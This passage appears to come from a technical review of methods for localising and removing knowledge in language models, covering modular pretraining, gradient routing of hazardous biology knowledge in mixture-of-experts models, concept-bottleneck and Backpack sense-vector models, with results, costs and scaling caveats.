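In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own small module in every feed-forward layer. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, removing a module worked about as well as never training on that subject. One training run therefore yields 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules.

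A model never trained on a subject can still predict text about it fairly well. Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of ordinary training compute that would have given the same loss. On children's stories about deadlines, a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, and a model with the relevant module removed scored 0.61. Presumably much of the ability to predict these stories comes from knowing ordinary English, which no method could remove without damaging everything else the model does.

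All these methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from finished mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they copy the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while extra penalties train the router to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. Finally, they delete the copies and apply a conventional unlearning method to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

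In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the copies lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model had scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points. Most of the MMLU loss in the biology experiments was in biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions, so removing the target knowledge also removed some related knowledge.

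The clean-up matters because relocation can be incomplete. In Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, removing the copies lowered the hazardous score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, because much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the network. The clean-up then lowered the score to 29.6%. Putting the copies back after the clean-up raised it to 61.9%, so the copies did hold some of the knowledge.

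Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions. With the best conventional method, Qwen3.5 went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%, while with theirs it rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, they kept the copies in place during this fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, as a developer would when preparing a model for release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly they could restore the knowledge.

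Routing also suits some concepts better than others. A developer can route whole virology papers, but past tense occurs in almost every document, often next to the present tense, so the developer would have to route individual words, as in the California experiment. Also, a removable module can only be kept or removed, while changing a sentence's tense requires replacing one value with another.

### Making predictions pass through names

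Concept-bottleneck models make predictions in two steps. A bird classifier, for example, might first score named properties such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from those scores alone. The design fixes where each concept is represented, and correcting a score should correct everything that depends on it.

The weakness is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests. If the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. Setting both scores to 1 then also erases this information about species. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents the classifier from using the decimals, but it also loses any information that the list of properties leaves out.

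Backpack language models, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2023, do something similar for the meanings of words. Each token has several sense vectors, and the model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of them. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert an ordinary model with 360 million parameters into a Backpack. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. They attribute the rise to having too few directions, since 32, one for each sense, capture only 85% of the variation in the model's final activation vectors, and capturing 95% takes 287. A model trained as a Backpack from the start need not have this problem.

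Cruz and Aji's solution leaves the original model unchanged and adds the senses beside it:

$$H = B + g\,M$$

$B$ is the original activation vector, $M$ is the weighted sum of sense vectors, and $g$ is a number that starts at zero and can increase during training. Perplexity stays at 25, and the senses are meaningful. For example, different senses of "article" cover published writing, news, law and topics of discussion.

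The drawback is that information can bypass the senses completely. Switching off a sense in $M$ leaves the word's meaning in $B$, so the edit has little effect. Cruz and Aji strengthened one sense by 20% in each of 5,161 cases, using the model's own predictions to choose the sense. This raised the probability of suitable substitutes for the word about 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a random sense. But the average increase was only about 0.1% of the original value, which would raise a probability of 10% to 10.01%. Because the effects were so small, the lack of visible side effects is not evidence that the edits were selective.

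### Cost and scale

| Route | Location | Reach | Selectivity | Cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap penalty | features still have to be found | better for names, not for locations | small, uneven gains | none measured on maths problems | 2 billion parameters |
| Sparse weights | small circuits for simple tasks | deleting a circuit breaks its task | effect on other tasks unclear | 100–1,000 times the compute | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
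| Gradient routing | chosen in advance | some knowledge settles elsewhere | neighbouring subjects suffer | about 5% of compute for Shilov and colleagues, 1–6 MMLU points for Jin and colleagues | 35 billion parameters |
| Added word senses | chosen in advance | the original path bypasses them | edits too weak to tell | almost none | 360 million parameters |

Moving one labelled subject into its own weights reduces efficiency by only a few per cent, so networks probably mix such subjects largely because nothing in training discourages it. Separating all concepts at once reduces efficiency far more, even allowing for unsuitable hardware, which suggests that mixing them also saves resources.

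There is no evidence yet that any of these methods works in a leading model. The largest test used a model with 35 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion process any one token. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the company's joint work with Roland and colleagues as preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

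Results so far suggest that gradient routing works better in larger models. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge was stored in the wrong parameters as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues found that removing a module made a larger difference to performance as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both studies measured how well models predict text, which may not match what they can do with the knowledge. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering the training data, can separate them cleanly.
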